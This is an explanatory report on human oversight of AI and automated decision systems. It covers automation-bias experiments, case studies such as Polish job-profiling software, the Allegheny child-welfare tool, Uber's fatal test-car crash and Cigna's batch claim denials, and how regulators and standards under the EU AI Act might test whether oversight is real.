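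A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared readers' answers before and after they saw an AI system's view. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points. On these averages, the system would improve readers' overall accuracy unless it was wrong in at least about three cases out of four. Readers can therefore show measurable automation bias and still be more accurate on average with the system than without it, although some patients will receive a worse diagnosis because of it.

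### Too much trust and too little

Several of the newest experiments found that people wrongly overrule AI systems at least as often as they wrongly accept their output, although complaints about human oversight usually concern the second error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so they reversed about 28% of the system's correct outputs and caught about 39% of its errors. They responded appropriately in 64% of trials, but would have done so in 75% by accepting everything.

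Changing the interface mainly changed how suspicious people were of the system's outputs. With one version, they caught 43.8% of errors and reversed 32.2% of correct outputs. With another, they caught 35.4% of errors and reversed 22.6% of correct outputs. People using the first version disagreed with the system more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad, so comparing the catch rates alone would be misleading.

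Teams in a question-answering contest were also more likely to pass up correct help from AI than to be misled by it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct help, and that AI misled them 1.7% of the times they had started with the right answer. Both rates are low, which suggests that people can work well with these systems when they know the subject and can discuss answers with colleagues.

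Oversight is much harder when the AI system is better at the task than the people overseeing it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 people a wide range of problems, from factual questions to detecting deception. The AI model, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% correctly, while the majority human answer was correct on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the problems. Even a perfect method of choosing when to use the human answer could therefore have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points.

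Xu and colleagues then took the problems on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. On problems the model got wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Models newer than GPT-5-mini make even fewer errors that non-experts are equipped to catch, at least on questions with a checkable answer.

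Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination helped where people were better than the AI at the task and hurt where the AI was better. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). They point out that the typical study lasted one session, offered no practice and never told participants whether they had been right.

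Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition. In these, human-AI teams tended to do slightly better than the better partner alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm this. The contrast was clearer when the software explained its advice. Explanations were associated with worse results when people got no feedback, and tended to be associated with better results when they did. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. None of the studies directly compared groups with and without feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments.

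In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed several of them with an AI assistant and could then change their answers. Without feedback, an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer in all four earlier conversations still persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the unreliable assistant's success rate fell to 21% and the reliable one's rose to 67%. With this feedback, four conversations were enough for people to tell a good adviser from a bad one.

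These experiments may overstate how careless professionals are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was strongest where paid online participants judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. It was much weaker, or absent, where experts did tasks from their own work. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026) likewise criticises research on reliance for rarely reproducing realistic decisions. But the heart-sound and diagnosis experiments tested people with medical training on medical tasks, and they still missed many errors. Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer and older, but it shows some pressures that are missing from laboratory experiments.

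### Three older cases

From 2014 until 2019, Poland's labour offices used software to profile unemployed people. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the state considered furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little help. The clerk could change the profile if it seemed wrong.

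Clerks in Poland overruled the profiling system in 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Its 2015 report gave several reasons, including lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Supreme Audit Office later judged the profiling ineffective, and the government abolished it after the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis.

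Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Since 2016 they have used a tool that scores each reported family from 1 to 20 by the predicted risk that a child will later be removed from home. The worker decides whether the county should investigate, but for some of the highest scores investigation is the default, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

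For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong data, so some of the scores workers saw were too high and others were too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated what the scores should have been and published the comparison in 2020 as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Although workers did not know about the fault, they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required approval. The study does not show that they caught every serious error.

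In a later study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9, whereas in the European hiring experiment people's own preferences added bias. The smaller gap doesn't prove that each of the workers' decisions was right.

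In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and could have braked or steered at any moment. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The driver was looking at a mobile phone until about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

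The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber. The company had cut the crew from two people to one, had no adequate way to counter the complacency that long, uneventful drives produce, and seldom checked recordings from the driver-facing camera. It had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Uber therefore relied more on human attention than before while doing less to sustain it. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

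| | Information apart from the AI output | Working conditions | Cost of disagreeing | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Polish labour offices** | An interview with the person | Little time for each case | Fear of supervisors' reaction | Changed 0.58% of profiles |
| **Allegheny hotline** | The caller's allegations and county records | Researching each report was part of the job | A supervisor's approval for some high scores | Followed wrong scores less often than correct ones |
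| **Uber test car** | A view of the road | One person on long, monotonous drives | Little, since braking was part of the job | Did not brake in time |

### Independent information, and a reason to use it

Hotline workers could compare the score with the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use, and with the family's history in the county's records. If the fault had made the tool miss an earlier report, the worker could still find it. Access to this information probably explains much of their success.

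But the Polish clerks had independent information too, since they had just talked to the person. The Uber driver could see the road, and the physicians in the heart-sound experiment could replay every recording. Access to the facts was necessary in all these cases, but it was not enough. The hotline workers also had to investigate before they decided, so they consulted the other information as a normal part of their work. The software had already given the Polish clerks an answer by the time they might have begun to reconsider.

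A second opinion can substitute for some of the reviewer's own knowledge. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's help, and three of its suggestions contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in general tests and a green, amber or red rating of each suggestion, based on assessments by three other AI models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other physicians. The trial tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown, but only the coloured rating indicated which suggestions to doubt.

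A second opinion helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. In the question-answering contest, AI misled teams in more than 10% of the cases where two systems gave the same wrong answer, compared with 1.7% overall. A benefits office that checked its scoring software with a similar product trained on the same past decisions could make its handlers more confident without reducing errors.

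### Time, workload and boredom

Lack of time, one of the Polish clerks' main problems, also affected participants in workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). The participants, who were psychologists and computer scientists, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline marks or on the kinds of answers they expected the system to mark wrongly. Participants also wanted a clearer account of their job.

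Experiments don't clearly show that time pressure by itself causes automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the earlier research ambiguous and concludes that the effect may depend on the task. An expert in a hurry may easily catch an obvious error, while someone with plenty of time may miss a subtle one. But a clerk who needs ten minutes to compare a profile with an interview cannot do it properly in two, however skilled they are.

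The Uber driver had the opposite problem, with almost nothing to do for long stretches, so more time would not have helped and even less work would have made things worse. A second crew member might have kept the driver alert, or at least noticed the phone. Employers have to give busy reviewers fewer cases and bored ones more to do, so a single legal limit on workload would suit some jobs and harm others.

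Some failures are also hard for any front-line worker to see, however their shifts are organised. A physician who meets one wrong output can't easily tell whether it is an isolated error or the start of a breakdown. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to notice when software is getting worse. In Allegheny, workers resisted individual wrong scores, but the fault that had produced them was discovered only by examining the data.

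### Who pays for an override?

An overseer who reverses an output usually faces extra work, a delay or an awkward conversation right away. The benefit goes to someone else, such as an applicant who never learns that the system would have refused them. If the overseer follows the software and it turns out to be wrong, the blame is easier to share. Overseers can therefore have good reason not to intervene, even when intervening would be better for the organisation.

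The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors fits this pattern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that workers judged by how many cases they complete should not suffer in their careers for taking the time to override a system. The book also gives the example of Kentucky judges who, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson, at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. Unlike temporary clerks, judges have secure jobs and high status, so they can disregard a score with little fear for their careers.

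Some Allegheny workers had to ask a supervisor before they could disagree with a score, but they resisted wrong scores anyway, which complicates this account. Asking for approval takes effort, but it needn't be threatening. If supervisors regard disagreement as part of the job, asking can even protect the worker, who no longer bears the decision alone. The Polish clerks had a simpler procedure for changing a result and used it far less, so the reaction people expect from their superiors may matter more than the number of steps.

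Incentives can also lead people to make the wrong decision about whether to override a system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants who rejected the discriminatory system's choice stood to earn less, and following it could look like loyalty to the employer. An employer that wants recruiters to correct discrimination has to tell them so and accept that performance scores may fall, because otherwise they will probably assume that it wants the highest score.

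Overseers seldom find out whether an override was right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained about this, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the complaint was justified. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A benefits office hears from refused applicants who appeal, but almost never from those who give up. Experience alone may therefore not make overseers better at knowing when to trust the software, unless someone reopens a sample of closed cases and tells them the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and employers have a good deal of control over accountability.

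### Reading a low override rate

The Polish figure of 0.58% could reflect either rubber-stamping or excellent oversight, depending on how often the software was wrong. If it assigned the wrong profile in 0.58% of cases and clerks changed exactly those, they did their job perfectly. If it was wrong in 20% of cases, they caught at most 3% of its errors.

The override rate can also miss corrections made before the software runs. A Polish clerk who thought somebody belonged in a different profile could have recorded an interview answer more generously, and no override would have been recorded. The evidence that oversight failed in Poland comes from the clerks, who described hurry and fear, and from the auditors, who had a low opinion of the profiling. The 0.58% override rate is consistent with that evidence but would prove little without it.

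A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment rejected the software's strongest advice almost half the time and still discriminated, and those in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* were wrong in about two of every three overrides. In Allegheny, researchers could judge the overrides because the fault left them with two scores for each call, the one the worker saw and the one the tool should have shown. The Polish statistics include no second score, so nobody can tell how many of the 99.42% of profiles that clerks left unchanged should have been changed.

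## Does ordering a human review make the review real?

People who are allowed to overrule software often fail to do so when they should, so a legislator might make review compulsory. Several organisations have worked under such a requirement, and in the best-documented cases a person took part, but it is unclear whether they checked anything. Compulsory review seems to work only if the reviewer has time to look, can learn something the software didn't know, and is accountable to someone for getting the decision right.

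### Cigna's signed denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments that it accepted for particular diagnoses. Software compared claims with the list and sent mismatches to the company's medical directors, who signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

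Issuing 300,000 denials takes about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in that period.

The savings depended on this speed. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Even at $200 each, full reviews of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million.

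Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and runs after treatment, so nobody is denied care. It also said the software merely matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. Whether the software counts as AI hardly matters here, because a doctor who signs off on a code-matching program's denials is in the same position as one who signs off on a neural network's.

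Cigna's better argument is that when a published policy lists the diagnoses that justify a test, a doctor needs only the codes and the policy to check a claim. A case in ProPublica's report shows how this can go wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that revealed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified.

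Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their plan documents promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading, holding that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court also let the patients rely on a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It reasoned that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

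At that stage the court had to take the patients' allegations as true, so it did not decide whether Cigna's doctors worked that fast. It dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients also lost their remaining claims because they offered no evidence against Cigna's statement that it had not used the system on them.

The facts are still in dispute. In its *Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint*, Cigna (2025) admits using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denies that the process is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026),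 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027.

### Uber's risk team

Uber's review procedure looked much more careful on paper. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued in the Dutch courts that software had made the decisions, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that the software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its members had to agree before an account was closed. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the district court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention".

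In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, it found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków-based team had talked to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

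The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible.

The district court had relied on Uber's description of its procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers did. It found that Uber, which was best placed to prove that someone in Kraków had opened a file, had failed to do so. It did not establish that nobody had. It is reasonable to look for an interview, because a driver may have an innocent explanation that isn't in the data. But an interview doesn't prove the review was real, since a company can hold a two-minute call after it has made up its mind.

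In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court likewise required human involvement to be more than token. It ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge its decisions, according to WageIndicator. But the court also held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision covers only decisions taken solely by automated means. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person takes the final decision. On the court's reading, a company doesn't have to explain the algorithm under that provision if its reviewer counts as meaningfully involved, so it has a reason to make its reviewers look involved.

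Uber was slow to comply, and a court ordered it to pay a €584,000 penalty in October 2023, according to Eurofound, an EU agency. The Dutch data protection authority has since fined the company nearly €825 million in a related case, as reported in CNIL's *Automated decisions*. That case concerns suspensions and account closures between 2018 and 2022. The authority said a computer had sometimes permanently closed the accounts of drivers with low ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent closures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

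### The strike on a school in Minab

A wrongly blocked driver can at least sue, but a mistaken military strike can't be undone. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

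Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from that how long anyone spent on each, because many officers can work at once and planners may have prepared targets in advance. More time might not have saved the school either. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer checking the target against the same file would have been as likely to approve it after an hour as after a minute, and only a newer source, such as a recent photograph, could have revealed the mistake. If officers ignored warnings, somebody already had the right information, and the failure was in how it was handled. Until the Pentagon publishes its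 findings, outsiders can't tell which of these problems mattered more.

### Are two reviewers better than one?

Uber's rule that two employees had to agree resembles the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches. Evidence from aviation suggests that adding a second person may not make review more reliable. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people work alone or in pairs on a simulated flight task, with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid had not flagged, or to follow a wrong instruction when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias reduced the second type of mistake but not the first.

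One probable reason is that each person relies on the other. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) found that people who shared responsibility for watching an automated system checked it less than people who watched it alone.

Hospitals provide evidence from real work, though without AI. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a child receives them. In *Associations between Double-checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. When the double check was compulsory, the second nurse checked independently in only about 1% of cases. In more than 90%, the first nurse passed on information that could influence the second, such as the dose they had calculated. Compulsory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses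 chose to double-check without being required to. Nurses who volunteer for a check may be more careful in general, so the study doesn't prove that making checks voluntary would reduce errors. It does suggest that nurses can comply almost completely with a double-check rule while rarely checking independently.

Two people can do much better if they really judge separately. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested specialists in comparing faces. Averaging the independent ratings of several examiners was substantially more accurate than relying on one. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm was even more accurate than combining two examiners, probably because people and software tend to make different mistakes.

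Independence matters because it affects how many false matches both reviewers confirm. If the first reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, the share that both confirm is 30% multiplied by the chance that the second reviewer also errs when the first has.

| How the second person works | Chance of repeating the first person's mistake | False matches that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Judges separately, and errs in unrelated cases | 30% | 9 in 100 |
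| Knows the first verdict and usually goes along with it | 80% | 24 in 100 |
| Signs whatever the first person signed | 100% | 30 in 100 |

The AI Act's requirement for separate verification rules out the bottom row and arguably the middle one. But even two people who never speak may make the same mistake if both see the same blurred image next to the same high similarity score. The provider could reduce this risk by hiding the score and the first person's verdict until the second person has entered their own. The Act doesn't explicitly require this, but it would be a sensible way to keep the verifications separate.

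Requiring two confirmations also means losing more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and they err independently, investigators lose 19% instead of 10%. That loss is usually worth accepting, because a false match may put an innocent person in jail, while a missed one delays an investigation.

The reviewers' skill may matter more than their number. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) studied software that screens passport applications for fraud. The software produced lists of similar faces, and people decided whether the applicant was among them. They made errors in over half of the cases with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while highly trained examiners did 20 percentage points better. An authority that assigns two ordinary officers may therefore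 satisfy the rule on numbers and still do worse than one that employs a single highly trained examiner. The Act's demand for "necessary competence" does give a regulator some grounds to object.

### Answerable for what?

A signature is supposed to make the signer feel responsible. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who did not have to answer for their work.

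The same research group had less success with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to how they flew a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel responsible. Professionals may also already feel responsible, so that a researcher's instruction changes little.

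The effect of having to justify a decision depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed decades of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that people think harder and more self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose opinion they don't know. The audience also has to be well informed and care about both accuracy and how people reached the decision. If people know what the audience wants, they tend to give it that.

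By this standard, Cigna's medical directors were accountable in an unhelpful way. Their names were on the letters, so they were formally responsible for every denial, but the company measured their speed. ProPublica reports that each received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared cases. A duty to review will probably produce fast reviews if the employer is free to measure only speed. Holding reviewers responsible for bad outcomes is not a complete solution either, since a reviewer who is punished for wrongly granting benefits but never for wrongly refusing them has an incentive to refuse.

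### Judging before seeing the answer

A rule could also require reviewers to record their own judgment before seeing the software's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of slowing people down. As a group, these designs made participants less likely to follow wrong advice than designs that showed the advice with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests employers would meet some resistance.

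The main drawback is that people who commit to an answer first also resist good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the software's findings agreed with the software less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task, which weakens the objection that reviewers lack time for it.

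Recording a reviewer's first answer also does not guarantee that the reviewer will stick to it, as the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues showed. But the record is evidence of an independent judgment, and Uber could not produce such evidence.

It is also hard to have reviewers judge a case before they know the software's answer when they see only flagged cases. Uber's team opened a file because of a fraud signal, and Cigna's doctors received claims that had already failed the match, so the reviewers knew the software's answer as soon as they received a file. To hide that answer, the employer would have to mix in cases that the software had cleared and pay people to review them.

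### When does a duty to review produce signatures?

Suppose the software at the benefits office is wrong in 5% of the refusals it recommends. A careful handler needs ten minutes to review a file and catches 80% of the errors, so catching one error takes an average of 25 files and just over four hours. If the supplier improves the software so that only 1% of its refusals are wrong, catching one takes 125 files and almost 21 hours. With either version, a handler can sign a refusal in a second without reading the file, and the refusal will nearly always be right.

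Now suppose the office expects each handler to finish 100 files a day. Reading them all would take almost 17 hours, so a handler who is legally required to read every file has to break either the law or the target. The supervisor will notice a missed target that evening, but an unread file may never be discovered. Ben Green's critique of oversight policies starts from a similar point, that they ask people to do something they mostly cannot do. In this office, though, the employer's target is part of what makes the task impossible, and the employer could change it.

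Disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing, which adds to the pressure on reviewers. A Cigna doctor could approve 50 denials together, but to reverse one, the doctor would presumably have had to pick it out and find a reason. If a form lets people agree in batches but disagree only one case at a time, a heavy workload pushes them towards agreement even if nobody tells them to agree. A law could forbid batch approval, which would be easier to enforce than a duty to think. Reviewers could still click through the files one by one, but they would find it harder to explain 121,000 separate clicks in two months.

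A duty to review works better where cases are few and the reviewer looks at new information. The doctor from outside Cigna who reviewed van Terheyden's case had one file to consider and read the medical record. Uber's interview with the fourth driver gave its staff a chance to hear an explanation that could not have been available to the fraud software. Both reviews took time, and an organisation can spend that time on a few hundred cases but not on hundreds of thousands.

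Lawmakers can keep the number of reviews down by requiring one only when the person affected asks for it, as the UK now does for most automated decisions. But few people ask. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a denial made through its matching process. If that held for the 300,000 denials in 2022, about 15,000 would have been reviewed again, and the batch signature would have been the only human review of the other 285,000.

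## How could a regulator tell working oversight from a show of it?

The Amsterdam appeal court had only a few closed accounts to consider, and it could hold Uber's lack of evidence against the company. A regulator inspecting a benefits office has thousands of decisions to review, most of them correct, and the office can produce job descriptions, training certificates and logs. These records can show that oversight is failing, but they are weak evidence that it works. To establish that it works, someone has to check whether overseers catch errors, which requires knowing which decisions are wrong.

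### From checklists to experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of ways to test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. The least demanding is a checklist, which an auditor uses to check whether the overseer knows about automation bias and has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. In the most demanding tests, researchers observe overseers using the system for a set time and measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining a score, to see which helps overseers most.

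A checklist is quick to use, but it covers the conditions for good oversight without testing whether the oversight works. For example, an auditor would probably give a product credit for explaining its recommendations. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

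Adding items to the list is of limited help. Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist could specify endless details, such as overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift, and that the right details depend on the job. Someone who supervises autonomous vehicles may have to stay vigilant for hours, while someone who oversees hiring software may need training in ethical reasoning.

An experiment measures the result directly, but it requires people who can design and interpret studies of human behaviour. Findings from one workplace may not apply to another, and they can go out of date. Langer and colleagues ask whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff, which could mean several studies a year in an office with high turnover.

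They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by ordering an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but an office whose oversight is only for show may have learned to fill in the checklist well. A regulator should therefore also run experiments at some randomly chosen offices, including ones with perfect paperwork.

Records are more useful for exposing bad oversight than for confirming good oversight. If a log shows that a handler approved each file in a second, the handler cannot have read them, but ten minutes per file would not prove that the handler had. Management instructions can be just as revealing. An inspector who finds a ban on overrides, or a target that rewards volume over accuracy, has little need for an experiment. According to the EDPS, some local managers in Poland's labour offices discouraged or even prohibited overrides of the profiling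 software because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and issued debt notices, many employees processed notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

Without concrete standards, however, an employer can defend almost any oversight arrangement. Langer and colleagues warn that organisations may justify their oversight after the fact as the best possible option. Small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department may instead give up on an AI system when they can't tell whether they would be using it lawfully.

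### Why one bad decision proves little

Automation bias is especially hard to prove. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that an occurrence of the bias could be evidence that somebody failed to make overseers aware of it, but add that a single decision will rarely show that the bias occurred. A handler who signed a wrongful refusal may have trusted the score too much, misread a payslip, or reached the same wrong conclusion independently.

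A court could order a re-enactment, in which overseers repeat the process under experimental conditions, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this would probably be too slow and expensive. A standardised test might one day cost less. However, they note that researchers still disagree about how well a similar tool, the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect unconscious bias, predicts behaviour, and this weakens it as evidence. A general test of automation bias could have the same problem, since a handler's score might not reliably predict how they handle benefit claims.

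For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert testimony. A psychologist could review what the overseers had learned about automation bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. This is more practical than a re-enactment, but unless the time stamps show decisions as fast as Cigna's alleged 1.2 seconds, the expert can usually say only that the conditions made bias likely.

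To call a decision biased, the expert also has to know what the right decision would have been. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider states that its software should select applicants from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and with such small numbers, one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's figure also doesn't bind the overseer, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. If the overseer accepts the list, the provider and a judge may disagree about whether oversight failed.

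The Act also regulates AI in court proceedings, where there is no independent answer to check decisions against, because only another legal procedure can establish that a judgment was wrong. At the benefits office, a regulator could test handlers only on files where the entitlement rules give a clear answer, but it would learn little about how they deal with disputed files.

### What the standards and guidelines ask for

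Technical standards could specify what providers have to demonstrate. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on several of the Act's requirements, including human oversight. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they then have to show that it meets the requirements.

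The drafters originally planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency in one standard, EN 18229-1, and VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) still described it that way in February. They have since split it, leaving only logging in Part 1 and moving human oversight to Part 3. The draft of Part 3 came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October, according to the German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Following a draft does not give providers a presumption of compliance.

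DIN's contents list for Part 3 shows one clause on awareness of automation bias and another headed "Testing for automation bias". Other headings cover the time an overseer has to react, "overload and conflict", and how to keep the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other. The testing clause is notable because Laux and Ruschemeier had predicted that standards bodies would be reluctant to require such a costly test for every high-risk system. They proposed that the standard at least refer to the current state of research, or include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists had verified.

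However, a standard for providers is not enough on its own. A software company can test its product before sale on people it recruits, but its customers' handlers often have more files and less time than the people in the test. A good result would show that the product makes oversight possible, but the regulator would still have to find out whether oversight happens in each office.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. The draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers human control and monitoring of AI systems and is meant for organisations of all types. It was open for comment until 16 February 2026. Because it offers guidance, it may help an office organise oversight, but it gives a regulator few requirements to check the office against.

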